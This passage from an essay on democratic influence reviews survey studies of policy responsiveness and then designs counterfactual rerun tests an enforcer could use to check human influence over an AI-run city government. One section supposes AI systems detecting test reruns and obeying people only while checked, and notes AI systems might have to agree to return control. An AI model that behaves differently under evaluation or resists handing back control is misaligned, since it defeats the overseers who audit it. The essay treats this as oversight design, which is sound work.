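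Enns makes a good case about congruence but doesn't answer Gilens's point about influence. If the two groups came to disagree more often, the middle might find that it had been getting its way only by coincidence. The figure of 20 outcomes also weights every policy equally, although twenty major tax and trade laws could affect everyone in the country. These data can't settle the moral question of whether people have reason to complain while the coincidence lasts.

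### Whether the data can separate the groups

Gilens and Page's result depends on distinguishing between two groups whose recorded opinions have a correlation of 0.94. Bashir tested whether their method could do this by simulating data in which average citizens had substantial influence (a β of about 0.4). In more than 20 percent of his trials, the method still estimated their influence to be essentially zero.

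Gilens replied that correlation between groups makes estimates less precise but does not bias them. He also found two errors in Bashir's simulation. Bashir had kept only about 5 percent of his simulated data sets, and in those the average estimate for ordinary citizens was already down to 0.11. He had also converted a continuous outcome to a yes-or-no one in a way that shrank the coefficients he meant to test. Without these two steps, fewer than 1 percent of trials gave a result near zero. Bartels thinks the flaws invalidate the simulation, and he seems to be right.

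This reply doesn't address another problem: the estimates for both groups come from the same surveys, so an oddly worded question can push both up or down together. By comparing similar questions from the same year, Gilens and Page estimated that such shared errors caused 17 percent of the covariance between the groups' opinions. Correcting for them lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78. Without this correction, Gilens and Page's regression gives implausible results. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found that the conclusions change with the size of the correction, and thinks that Gilens and Page made it too large.

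Gilens also used a second method, which many later researchers copied. He looked only at questions on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 points and estimated β for each group separately. For the richest and poorest groups, 723 questions qualified. The estimate was 0.46 for the richest group and 0.02 for the poorest.

Enns showed that this method can hide responsiveness through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears in the combined data. The invented figures below give the share of policies adopted at each level of support among the poor, with equal numbers of policies in the two middle columns at 50 percent.

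| Support among the poor | Policies the affluent like more | Policies the affluent like less | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | none | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | none | 40% | 40% |

Within each type of policy, proposals with more support among the poor are adopted more often. But policies that the affluent like more than the poor do are adopted more often than other types, and by definition they tend to have less support among the poor. The two patterns cancel out, so in the last column the government appears to ignore the poor.

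Gilens's data have the same structure. When Enns added a variable for whether the affluent liked a policy more, the estimate for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the estimate for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. The uncorrected method has also produced strange results elsewhere, which is a good reason to distrust it. Other researchers had used it to conclude that American policy ignores women's preferences or even moves against them. When Enns applied it to political parties, he found no response to Democrats or independents over two decades.

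Enns simulated three governments: one that responded equally to rich and poor, one that responded only to the rich, and one that responded only to the poor. After he corrected for Simpson's paradox, all three produced almost the same estimates, about 0.3 for each group. Similar estimates therefore do not show that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. Enns concluded that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds to any particular income group.

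The statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-authored the estimates of decisive votes in 2008, asked Enns how much this changes. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), Gelman wrote that if policies pass more often when the affluent like them more, that sounds close to what people had understood Gilens to be saying. Enns replied that this pattern is not clearly an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. Under this pattern, the affluent's greater support made the cut more likely to pass, even though most of them opposed it.

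The pattern also remains among policies with equal support from the affluent, so the influence of the affluent can't fully explain it. Billionaires, business lobbies or the politicians' own views might explain it. Gilens's affluent group is not a proxy for billionaires, since a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

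Enns thinks the data can at least show that policy responds to the public as a whole. With all variables on the same scale, his estimates were 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. But the general public's opinions correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent, so public opinion would still predict what officials did even if they listened only to the affluent. The finding is evidence against the idea that policy is unrelated to what people want, but it doesn't rule out democracy by coincidence.

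### Evidence from other countries

Bartels reports that studies of other rich democracies usually find large inequalities of influence and smaller inequalities of congruence. If so, American campaign finance and weak American unions can't be the whole explanation. But Enns's 2026 criticism applies to much of this work too. Some of the studies use only questions on which groups differ, and others add the difference between the groups to the regression. Enns shows that adding this difference either forces the two groups' estimates to be equal and opposite or just rewrites the original model. So the cross-national pattern is less secure than it seemed in 2023.

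Researchers also struggle to establish what causes what. Countries whose citizens favor a generous welfare state tend to have one, but people may have come to favor it because they grew up with it. Mads Elkjær found that government spending in Denmark followed the preferences of high earners most closely. He suggested that high earners were better informed about the economy and so tended to want what the government was going to do anyway.

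Elkjær and Torben Iversen also studied 21 democracies and concluded that the middle class largely decides how much governments redistribute. When Bartels added a measure of which parties had governed each country, the apparent effect of middle-class opinion disappeared. He took this as a sign that politicians' preferences mattered more. However, voters help choose the governing parties, so holding the party fixed removes the influence people have through elections, which may be most of their influence.

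### Experiments, close elections and new voters

Stronger evidence comes from cases where chance or a change in the law altered people's influence but little else. Close elections are one example, and the studies of the U.S. House used them to show how much the winner's party changes a seat's votes. Devin Caughey, Christopher Warshaw and Yiqing Xu applied the method to policy in American states from 1936 to 2014. Until the 1980s, party control had almost no effect on how liberal a state's policies were. The effect has grown since then but remains small compared with the differences between states and with the gap between the parties' voting records. A change in who wins can therefore have a large effect on legislators' votes but a much smaller one on the law.

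Experiments can directly test whether legislators respond to opinion. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a proposed tax rebate and sent half the members of the state's lower house, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. The members who got the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Constituents' opinions made a difference once legislators knew them, which suggests that legislators often don't know them. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to telephone randomly chosen legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

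Access to politicians is unequal. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the request described the attendees as donors rather than as constituents. The experiment measured who got a meeting, not whether the meeting changed any policy. Bartels doubts that experiments will ever explain much about influence over policy, because the policy process is too large and complicated. Experiments are good at showing that influence on a particular bill is possible, but measuring total influence over many decisions would require hundreds of them.

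Studies of franchise extensions come closest to measuring the effect of the right to vote itself. Grant Miller compared American states before and after they let women vote, which they did at different times. Local spending on public health rose soon afterward, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. States might have been changing in other ways at the same time, but the decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, as one would expect if the new spending was responsible.

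Brazil's paper ballots were so hard to fill in that many less educated people accidentally cast invalid votes. In 1998, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic machines, which were much easier. Thomas Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and below that cutoff and found that the machines greatly increased the number of valid votes. States where more people voted by machine then spent more on health care, and less educated mothers there had fewer underweight babies. These people already had the legal right to vote, but it began to affect policy only when the state could count their votes.

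Both studies are strong evidence that voting changed important outcomes. But they measure the effect of a large, one-time change on a few kinds of spending. An enforcer could not use them to find out whether a population that has had the vote for a century still influences policing, for example.

### What the surveys leave out

Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, so Gilens's data leave out ideas that never reached the agenda. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that no policy reaches the agenda unless some of the richest 1 percent support it. If so, the public might have real influence over which of the remaining options wins but none over what the options are. Nobody has tested this suggestion, and doing so would require data on proposals that never reached the agenda.

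The studies also count every survey question equally. At least nine of the questions concerned NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and Bashir notes that each counted as a separate victory for the affluent although there was only one agreement. An enforcer could merge such duplicates and weight each remaining question by importance. The result would depend on the weights, and a handful of wars and tax laws might outweigh a thousand smaller policies, so that the regression would rest on too few cases to be reliable.

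All these regressions also take people's survey answers as the starting point. Americans support spending on "welfare" much less than spending on "assistance to the poor", so the wording of a question changes the opinion to which the government is supposed to respond. If officials first persuade the public to support a policy and then adopt it, β will be high even though the government influenced the public rather than the reverse. A survey from the year of the decision may come too late to show what people wanted before the persuasion began.

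## How an enforcer could measure human influence across many decisions

Survey studies have to infer influence from past decisions, because nobody can rerun a past Congress with a different public. An enforcer overseeing a government run largely by AI could have an advantage, because AI systems can record the information they receive and the enforcer can rerun copies of them with different information.

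Suppose a city makes 100,000 decisions a year, and AI systems make or prepare nearly all of them. Residents still vote, comment on plans, sit on review panels and file appeals. Each year an enforcer must certify that these activities affect important outcomes. Researchers have proposed several measures it could use, though not all of them measure influence.

### What researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate indicators for each social system. For the economy, they would track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor's and capital's. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content AI creates. For the state, they would track whether laws become too complex for people to understand, and how large a role AI plays in legal processes, policymaking and security.

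A sharp rise in these figures would be a useful warning, but they mostly measure how much of the work AI does rather than whose choices determine the result. AI could draft every law in the city without reducing the residents' influence, as long as it always followed their votes. And if officials wrote every law themselves and ignored the votes, the residents would have no influence even though AI did none of the work.

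In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) come closer to measuring influence. They study decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle the outcome if they all choose alike. A minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

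In their model, AI erodes human influence when people lose their place in the decision, AI systems gain one, or AI systems control which options people see. The table applies these three routes to a council of five that decides by majority.

| Council | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 3 | 0 |
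| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people choosing from an AI system's shortlist | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When two people and three AI systems decide by majority vote, nine of the ten possible three-member majorities include at least one person. But if the three systems are copies of one model and always agree, the two people never affect the result.

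The last row looks the same as the first, even if the AI system has removed eight of ten possible budgets from the list. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux called this route practically invisible, because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded. An enforcer could correct the count by including the eight missing budgets, since the council's coalitions can choose between the two on the list but can't adopt any of the others.

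The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition is one AI system, people have lost all their influence. But a council of five people that can act only unanimously also has a single minimal decisive coalition, so the enforcer must check who belongs to the coalition.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that AI systems would try to increase. An enforcer could use it as a yardstick instead. It starts from a list of goals a person might have, without any assumption about which ones she does have. For each goal, one estimates the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

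power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₖ²)

where C₁ is the discounted probability for the first goal, and so on. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice. Someone who can reliably attain any one of four goals has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she had only a 50 percent chance of attaining whichever one she pursued, the sum would be 4 × 0.25, or 1, and she would have 0 bits.

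This measure distinguishes influence from congruence, which is a match between the outcome and what a person wants. A resident who can decide whether the clinic stays open can attain either outcome, so she has 1 bit of influence. If the clinic will stay open whatever she does, she can attain only one outcome and has 0 bits, even if she wants that outcome.

Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to those with the least power when combining people's scores. At one setting of their formula, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while two people with 0 and 10 bits have a combined score of about 0. Another formula combines scores over time and penalizes periods in which people have little power.

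The measure treats all goals alike, so independent control over whether each of ten benches is red or green counts for 10 bits, while control over whether the hospital stays open counts for 1. An enforcer would have to weight goals by importance. Like the strict individual test, the measure also has a problem with large electorates, since one vote among a million hardly changes anyone's chance of attaining a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could calculate the power of groups instead.

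A more serious difficulty is that all the probabilities come from a model of the world and of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking". They also acknowledge that a system maximizing their measure might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped those people attain their goals. They call for independent researchers to try to make the approach fail.

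Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share in decisions that a person and a machine make together. They take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the machine did, and divide it by the total uncertainty about the outcome. If a machine recommends approval in half of all cases and a reviewer unpredictably reverses one recommendation in ten, her share is 47 percent. It falls to 8 percent if she reverses one in a hundred.

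Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system whose human operator makes the final decision on every target. In their model, the operator's share falls below 20 percent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. The share rises to between 40 and 50 percent if the operator and the machine's designers have very different views about which errors are worse.

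These results explain how someone can have full authority and little measured influence. But an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get a 100 percent share of influence, while one who carefully checked every recommendation and agreed would get zero. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds a measure of how reasonable the person's action was in a single past case, which should identify the coin tosser. To credit the careful operator, the enforcer would have to find out what would have happened if she had disagreed.

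An enforcer should also be wary of reducing human influence to one number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but explains that the scale is uncalibrated and does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

### Changing the input and running the decision again

The enforcer could test influence directly by changing what people contributed to a decision:

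1. Draw a sample from a complete list of the year's decisions.
2. For each one, recover what the AI systems knew and what people contributed, such as votes, comments or a veto.
3. Replace the people's contribution with a plausible alternative and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run the process again. A copy of the same AI system can repeat its own steps, while steps that involved people need a simulation or real reviewers working on copies of the files.
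5. Compare the two outcomes, including how much they differ and whether the change went in the direction of the new input.

AI systems often give different answers to the same question, so the enforcer should also rerun decisions with the original input. If 5 percent of outcomes change when the input is changed, but 3 percent change even when it stays the same, only about 2 percentage points are evidence of influence.

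The measured influence also depends heavily on what the human decisions are compared with. Suppose a residents' panel reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, approves 950 and rejects 50. The city always obeys the panel, and a recommendation takes effect automatically if the panel does nothing.

| Alternative | What the enforcer does | Outcomes that change |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Reverses each of the panel's decisions | 1,000 (100 percent) |
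| Absent | Removes the panel | 50 (5 percent) |
| Typical | Substitutes the panel's decision on another file, drawn at random | About 95 (9.5 percent) |

Reversing the panel's decisions measures what it could have done, which is mainly what the counterfactual-influence criterion is about. But the figure would be 100 percent even if the members never read the files or were afraid to reject anything. Removing the panel measures what it added to the AI system's judgment, but a low figure is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Substituting a typical decision measures how much ordinary variation in people's choices matters.

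The right alternative depends on the purpose. An enforcer checking a right to veto should start with the opposite choice, but count it only if the panel could really have made it. If similar panels in other cities sometimes reject similar recommendations, that is some evidence that this one could have too. A large gap between the results for the opposite choice and the typical choice is a reason to find out why the panel so rarely uses its veto.

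To detect a panel's influence when the drafting system anticipates its veto, the enforcer has to start the rerun before the recommendation is drafted. It could tell a copy of the system that the panel has different views and see whether the recommendation changes. Political scientists who study presidential vetoes have to wait for a new president to make a similar comparison, and by then Congress may have changed too.

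In an election, changing a single ballot would almost never change the result. The enforcer could apply the group-level test by switching a random tenth of the ballots, or by changing ballots to match a realistic shift in opinion.

### How many decisions to test

Suppose that people's input changes about 2 percent of outcomes and the enforcer wants to estimate this rate to within half a percentage point. For the usual 95 percent confidence, the number of decisions it needs is

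n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the rate and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.02 and m = 0.005, n is about 3,000. Halving the margin would take four times as many. If the enforcer tested 3,000 decisions and none changed, it could conclude with the same confidence that the true rate was no more than about 0.1 percent.

But a random sample of 3,000 may include few or none of the most important decisions. Suppose 100 of the city's 100,000 decisions carry half the total importance. The sample will contain about three of them, and one sample in 20 will contain none. Now suppose residents of two such cities influence 2 percent of ordinary decisions, but none of the 100 major decisions in the first city and 40 in the second. The unweighted rate is about 2 percent in both, but the importance-weighted rate is 1 percent in the first and 21 percent in the second. With only three major decisions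 in the sample, each one that residents influenced would raise the weighted estimate by about 17 percentage points.

The enforcer should therefore draw each decision with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the unweighted share of drawn decisions that change estimates the weighted rate. In this city, half the draws would land on the same 100 decisions, so it would do better to test all 100 and draw 2,900 from the rest. The sampling error in the weighted rate would then be about a quarter of a percentage point.

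That precision depends on how the decisions are weighted. People who disagree about which 100 decisions are major would need different samples, so the enforcer should test every decision that any reasonable set of weights would rank near the top.

### Influence through several channels

People can affect the same decision through several channels, such as an election, a review panel and a court. An enforcer who changes one channel at a time can miss the channels' combined influence. Suppose the council votes to close the clinic and the residents' panel approves, but the city would keep it open only if both objected. Reversing either decision alone would change nothing, so the enforcer would wrongly conclude that neither body had any influence.

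Modelers have the same problem when they study which inputs affect a result. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) calls the failure to detect joint effects the crucial limitation of changing one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, illustrate this limitation with a cube whose three dimensions stand for three inputs. A modeler who changes one input at a time from the center can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the reachable points lie inside a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only a quarter of one percent of the space.

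Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If each of 20 channels can keep its actual input or switch to an alternative, a single decision has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

The enforcer can instead put the channels in a random order and switch them one at a time, recording how much the outcome changes at each step. It repeats this with other random orders and averages each channel's contributions. For the clinic, whichever channel switches second changes the outcome, so the council and the panel each score one half. The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value. The Shapley-Shubik index applies the same calculation to voters.

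Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, show how many random orders are enough:

number of orders = ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and r is the range of contributions a channel could make. If contributions lie between 0 and 1, 738 orders are enough to estimate a channel's score to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If switching a channel can also undo an earlier change, contributions range from −1 to 1 and about 2,950 orders are needed.

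The formula doesn't depend on the number of channels, and each order can be used to measure all 20. In the first case, the enforcer would need fewer than 15,000 reruns, compared with more than a million to test every combination. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) suggests storing results, which would avoid more reruns because different orders often produce the same combination. For example, every order begins by switching one of the same 20 channels.

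Even so, 15,000 reruns for each of 3,000 decisions would total 45 million. If the enforcer needs only each channel's average influence across the city, it can use one random order per decision, which takes about 60,000 reruns in total. It can save the longer analysis for the most important decisions.

The random orders also produce combinations that would be unlikely in practice, because votes, comments and panel decisions usually move together when public opinion shifts. The enforcer should therefore also switch all the channels at once, as if the public had wanted something different, to learn whether people have influence through the channels combined before dividing it among them.

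### How a government could game the measure

Once the results have consequences, the city has a reason to improve its score without giving residents more influence. It could do this by holding votes on questions that divide residents evenly and whose answers it doesn't care about, such as which of two similar contractors should run the clinic. Close votes would raise the score because they are easier to flip. If the enforcer switches a tenth of all ballots from the winning side to the losing side, a 52–48 result becomes 42–58 and flips, while a 70–30 result becomes 60–40 and the outcome stands. To guard against this tactic, the enforcer should weight each vote by how much its possible outcomes differ. It should also include decisions that residents asked to make but the city kept for itself.

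Adding trivial decisions would work even better against an unweighted measure. Suppose residents influence 2 percent of 100,000 decisions, and the city then adds 100,000 decisions about benches and gives residents full control over them. Their rate rises to 51 percent. If each bench decision has a thousandth of an ordinary decision's weight, the rate rises only to about 2.1 percent. Weighting works only if the city can't set the weights.

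A subtler method is to obey people only when the enforcer is checking. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. An AI system might detect that it was in a rerun and respond more to people's input than usual. If the enforcer chose the sample after the decisions were final, the city could not treat the sampled decisions differently while making them. The enforcer should also make reruns look like ordinary work, keep its own copies of the AI systems, and follow decisions to their effects, for example by checking that a clinic recorded as saved by residents is seeing patients.

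People can also influence a decision too late to change its effects. Suppose a resident wins an appeal against the closure 18 months later, after the staff have found other jobs and the city has sold the building. Her appeal changed the official decision but not what happened to the patients. The enforcer should compare what would have happened at fixed dates, such as one month and one year after the original decision, and give no credit when only the official decision changed.

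The city's AI systems could also influence what people submit. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who cares about a forest but has no time to write a public comment on plans to clear it. She asks an AI assistant to draft one, and the draft misstates her position. If the enforcer replaces that comment and the decision changes, it will credit her with the assistant's influence. The enforcer would need an independent record of her views, perhaps from an interview before she used the assistant.

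Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterward. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor substitute for the enforcer's test.

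Passing the test once is not enough, because people's reliance on AI can grow afterward. Oberman points out that checking an AI adviser at launch measures something that later interactions change. The enforcer should repeat the test at unpredictable times and track how the results change.

### Who checks the enforcer

An enforcer that runs the simulation can produce almost any result by choosing the alternatives or adjusting the model. Even an enforcer acting in good faith can get a wrong result. Suppose people influence 2 percent of decisions and the simulation detects 90 percent of those cases, but also reports a change in 1 percent of decisions where nothing would have changed. The measured rate will be about 2.8 percent. If people have no influence, it will be 1 percent. A larger sample won't correct this, because the same error affects every part of it.

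An outside auditor could estimate these errors by planting decisions where the human influence is already known. For example, it could include comments that never reached the city, which cannot have influenced anything, and votes that the city's software carries out automatically. If the enforcer reports that the undelivered comments changed 1 percent of outcomes, the auditor knows how often the enforcer finds influence that isn't there.

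Planted cases are simpler than most real decisions, so the auditor should also compare the simulation's predictions with real experiments. In the New Mexico experiment, researchers sent survey results to a random half of the legislators. The city could similarly send its AI systems an extra survey of residents' views for a random half of its minor decisions. If the enforcer predicts that the surveys will change 10 percent of those decisions and they change only 1 percent, its simulation is unreliable. Such an experiment wouldn't take away anyone's vote or appeal, but it couldn't test predictions about rare decisions such as going to war.

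Dividing the measurement among several bodies would make it harder to manipulate. One body could set the weights, another could draw the sample by public lottery, and two or more teams using different models could run the simulations. The teams should publish their methods before they know which decisions are in the sample. If they all rely on AI systems from one company, they might still share the same blind spots, and shared errors would be hard to detect by comparing their results.

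The enforcer's own verdicts are important decisions too. An auditor could give it strong evidence that a certificate was wrong and see whether it reversed its verdict. Someone would then have to audit the auditor, but the final check need not be as capable as the systems it examines. A randomly chosen panel of residents could pick 20 decisions at random, read the records and ask the people affected whether the reported outcomes were real. Twenty decisions are too few to estimate a 2 percent rate, but enough to expose widespread fabrication. If half the records were false, the chance of picking 20 true ones would be about one in a million.

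### After a failed test

When a city fails the test, the enforcer should first find out why. Residents' comments might have no effect because the AI systems ignore them, because they arrive too late, or because every available option leads to much the same result. These problems need different remedies, and simply ordering the city to raise its score could make things worse. The city might obey a random share of comments, or have its AI systems make deliberate mistakes for residents to correct.

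If the panel approves everything because it has no time to read the files, the city could give it more time and fewer files. It could also change the default for important decisions, so that a recommendation lapses unless the panel approves it. Where AI systems hold too many of the deciding votes, the city could give seats back to people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The example of the three identical AI systems suggests that such a rule should require enough people to change the result, rather than just one.

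Past decisions are harder to deal with because canceling all of them would hurt people who had relied on them, and most would probably have come out the same way anyway. The enforcer could reopen the important decisions that would have changed with different input if the city had listened, and leave the rest in place while the city fixes the process. Germany's constitutional court did something similar when it left the Bundestag in office but set a deadline for a new electoral law.

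If the city doesn't comply, the enforcer could suspend the AI systems' authority in the area that failed until people pass a new test there. That threat is credible only if the city can manage without those systems. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations keep the expertise they would need to restore human decision-making and test whether they could do so. The city could practice by having people run one department without AI for a week, as hospitals practice for power cuts.

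In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gave three reasons people might be unable to take back control later. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. The enforcer therefore has to act while these problems are still small. It also needs a way to carry out its orders without relying on the AI systems it is testing, such as human staff with the access and training to disconnect them.

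## How much influence is enough, and whether influence is the right test

An enforcer that has measured people's influence still has to decide how much to demand. Equality is not a sufficient standard, though it may seem the obvious one because democracies give everyone one vote. People can have equal influence when nobody has any, like the council members whom the mayor ignores.

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, argue that everyone should have enough of a say, rather than an equal one. They compare a society in which nobody has a vote with one in which everybody does. If only equality matters, the two societies are equally good, which they find hard to believe. An egalitarian could reply that people should have some influence as well as equal influence. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that this reply borrows from their view, because equality alone can't explain why anyone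 should have any influence.

They still support one person, one vote, because they regard political influence as a positional good, one whose value to you depends on how much others have. A single vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has one, but it is worth little if everyone else has two. People with fewer votes than others are therefore likely to have too little say.

But the number of votes people hold is a poor guide to their influence, which affects one of Bengtson and Nielsen's examples. They imagine a society in which everyone has two votes except a person called Random, who has one. They think this is intuitively worse than a society in which Random has two votes and everyone else has one. Under majority rule with full turnout, however, Random has no influence if the number of voters is even, and as much as anyone else if it is odd. If three voters have 2, 2 and 1 votes, any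 two of them can win, so all three have equal power. If four have 2, 2, 2 and 1, the last can never change the result. Random would have no influence in an electorate of 5,000,000 and an equal share in one of 5,000,001. Bengtson and Nielsen could accept this, since they say that influence matters, not votes as such.

### Large electorates and lottery voting

A growing population is a harder case for Bengtson and Nielsen's view. If a society keeps adding people and gives each a vote, everyone remains equal, but eventually each vote has too little effect to give anyone enough of a say. They reply that this would be as objectionable as a society without votes, and that there may be reasonable limits to the size of a self-governing people.

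Those limits could be very tight. Suppose everyone must have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. On the coin-toss model, the largest acceptable electorate has about 640,000 voters, which would allow national elections in Iceland but not in Denmark. But Danish voters can replace their government as thoroughly as Icelandic voters can, so it is hard to believe that only Icelanders have a meaningful vote. If the chance is instead one divided by the number of voters, as it roughly is in competitive elections, the limit is 1,000 voters. A lower minimum chance would raise these limits but not remove them.

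Changing the voting rule could protect individual influence. In lottery voting, everyone casts a ballot and officials randomly draw the one that decides the vote. Each of n voters then has a 1/n chance of deciding the outcome, however lopsided opinion is. The table applies this rule to the town of 1,000 where 600 people always vote one way and 400 the other. In the last row, the town agrees more than usual.

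| | Majority vote | Lottery voting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given resident decides | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the 400 get their way | 0 | 40% |
| Average share of residents who get their way | 60% | 52% |
| Chance of getting something that 990 residents want | 100% | 99% |

By the strict individual test, lottery voting gives everyone in this town more influence. It also helps the 400, who would otherwise lose every time. But many people would see no gain in self-government, because one randomly chosen resident decides each question and only a unanimous town can be sure of the result. If 990 residents agree on each of 100 decisions, they have a 63 percent chance of losing at least once.

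Kolodny uses a similar point against the idea that democracy serves each person's interest in control. He says such an interest would seem to support a lottery for control instead of democracy. *Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (Ingham 2021) cites an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming a plantation overseer. The losers must work under the overseers' arbitrary rule, so the fair draw doesn't make them the overseers' equals.

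Randomness itself is not the problem with lottery voting. A random panel of 101 residents almost always sides with a 60 percent majority, whereas a single random ballot matches that majority only 60 percent of the time.

A minimum level of influence for the public as a whole handles these cases better. An enforcer could require that a majority be able to settle every vital matter, either directly or by replacing those who decide it, and that everyone have an equal vote. This standard doesn't get harder to meet as the electorate grows, and lottery voting fails it.

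Lovett (2021), in *Must Egalitarians Condemn Representative Democracy?*, derives a similar requirement from the value of equality. Elected representatives have far more power than other citizens, so anyone who values democracy because it makes power equal seems bound to object to them. Lovett answers that this extra power is not objectionable if the people control their representatives. He thinks popular control of representatives in the United States is loose, so existing democracies don't automatically meet this requirement.

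A public minimum does not protect a minority that everyone else always outvotes. Bengtson and Nielsen imagine giving two votes to a persistent minority of one in an electorate of 5 million. They suspect that she would still have too little say, because the others would outvote her anyway. The enforcer would therefore need to test such minorities separately.

### A ruler who always does what people want

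Suppose a ruler can predict what residents want on every question and always does what most of them want. Elections continue, but nobody counts the ballots. If most residents came to want a local clinic closed, the ruler would close it. Residents get what majority voting would have given them, and more reliably, because confusing ballots and low turnout no longer distort the result. Someone who values only congruence between policy and public preferences would see no loss, since on that view voting was just a crude way to find out what people wanted, and the ruler has a better one.

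On this view, a mayor is wrong to ignore the vote and do something unpopular, but ignoring the vote is acceptable whenever the decision matches what people want. Even the New Haven show of hands would be acceptable if residents wanted everything in the grant application.

Kolodny's distinction between correspondence and influence helps to explain what the residents have lost. The outcome matches their wishes because the ruler predicts them, so their wishes do affect it. But nothing they do can affect it any longer. Although a perfect predictor would have foreseen different votes and decided differently, the ballots still wouldn't have caused the decision. If an enforcer changed the ballots and left the prediction alone, the outcome would stay the same.

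With any realistic predictor, the loss is serious. A ruler who makes 100,000 decisions a year and is right about 99.9 percent of them still makes 100 mistakes a year, and the residents have no way to correct them. Many people don't form a view until an upcoming vote leads them to discuss the question, so the ruler would have to guess how a debate that never happened would have ended. The ruler might also stop caring what the residents want.

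A defender of congruence can rule out all of these problems by assumption. The only remaining loss may then be the joint authorship that Lovett and Zuehl value, and someone who doesn't value it could reasonably prefer the predictor. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a deity whose algorithm turns current social conditions into perfectly just laws. Bengtson and Nielsen use this as an example of a society in which nobody has a say. They consider that bad even though the laws are perfect.

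A defender of the influence test can accept good predictions. The ruler could keep predicting while residents had the right to demand a binding vote on any decision. If the predictions were perfect, these votes would never change anything, but the right would still be meaningful because it would let residents overrule a mistake. It would also be little burden, since people would seldom have a reason to use it.

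### Influence as protection from inferiority

In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy. On his view, equal influence matters because it helps to prevent this. If I have as much opportunity to influence a decision as anyone else, I can't say that the decision puts me beneath any particular person. How much influence each of us has is less important than whether we have equal opportunity for it.

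Under this theory, many hollow rights are objectionable. Bistagnino (2025) explains in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* that, for Kolodny, citizens can be the equals of powerful officials only if the people as a whole control those officials. Voters must influence what officials do as well as choose them, because officials who won an election and then ignored the voters would rank above them.

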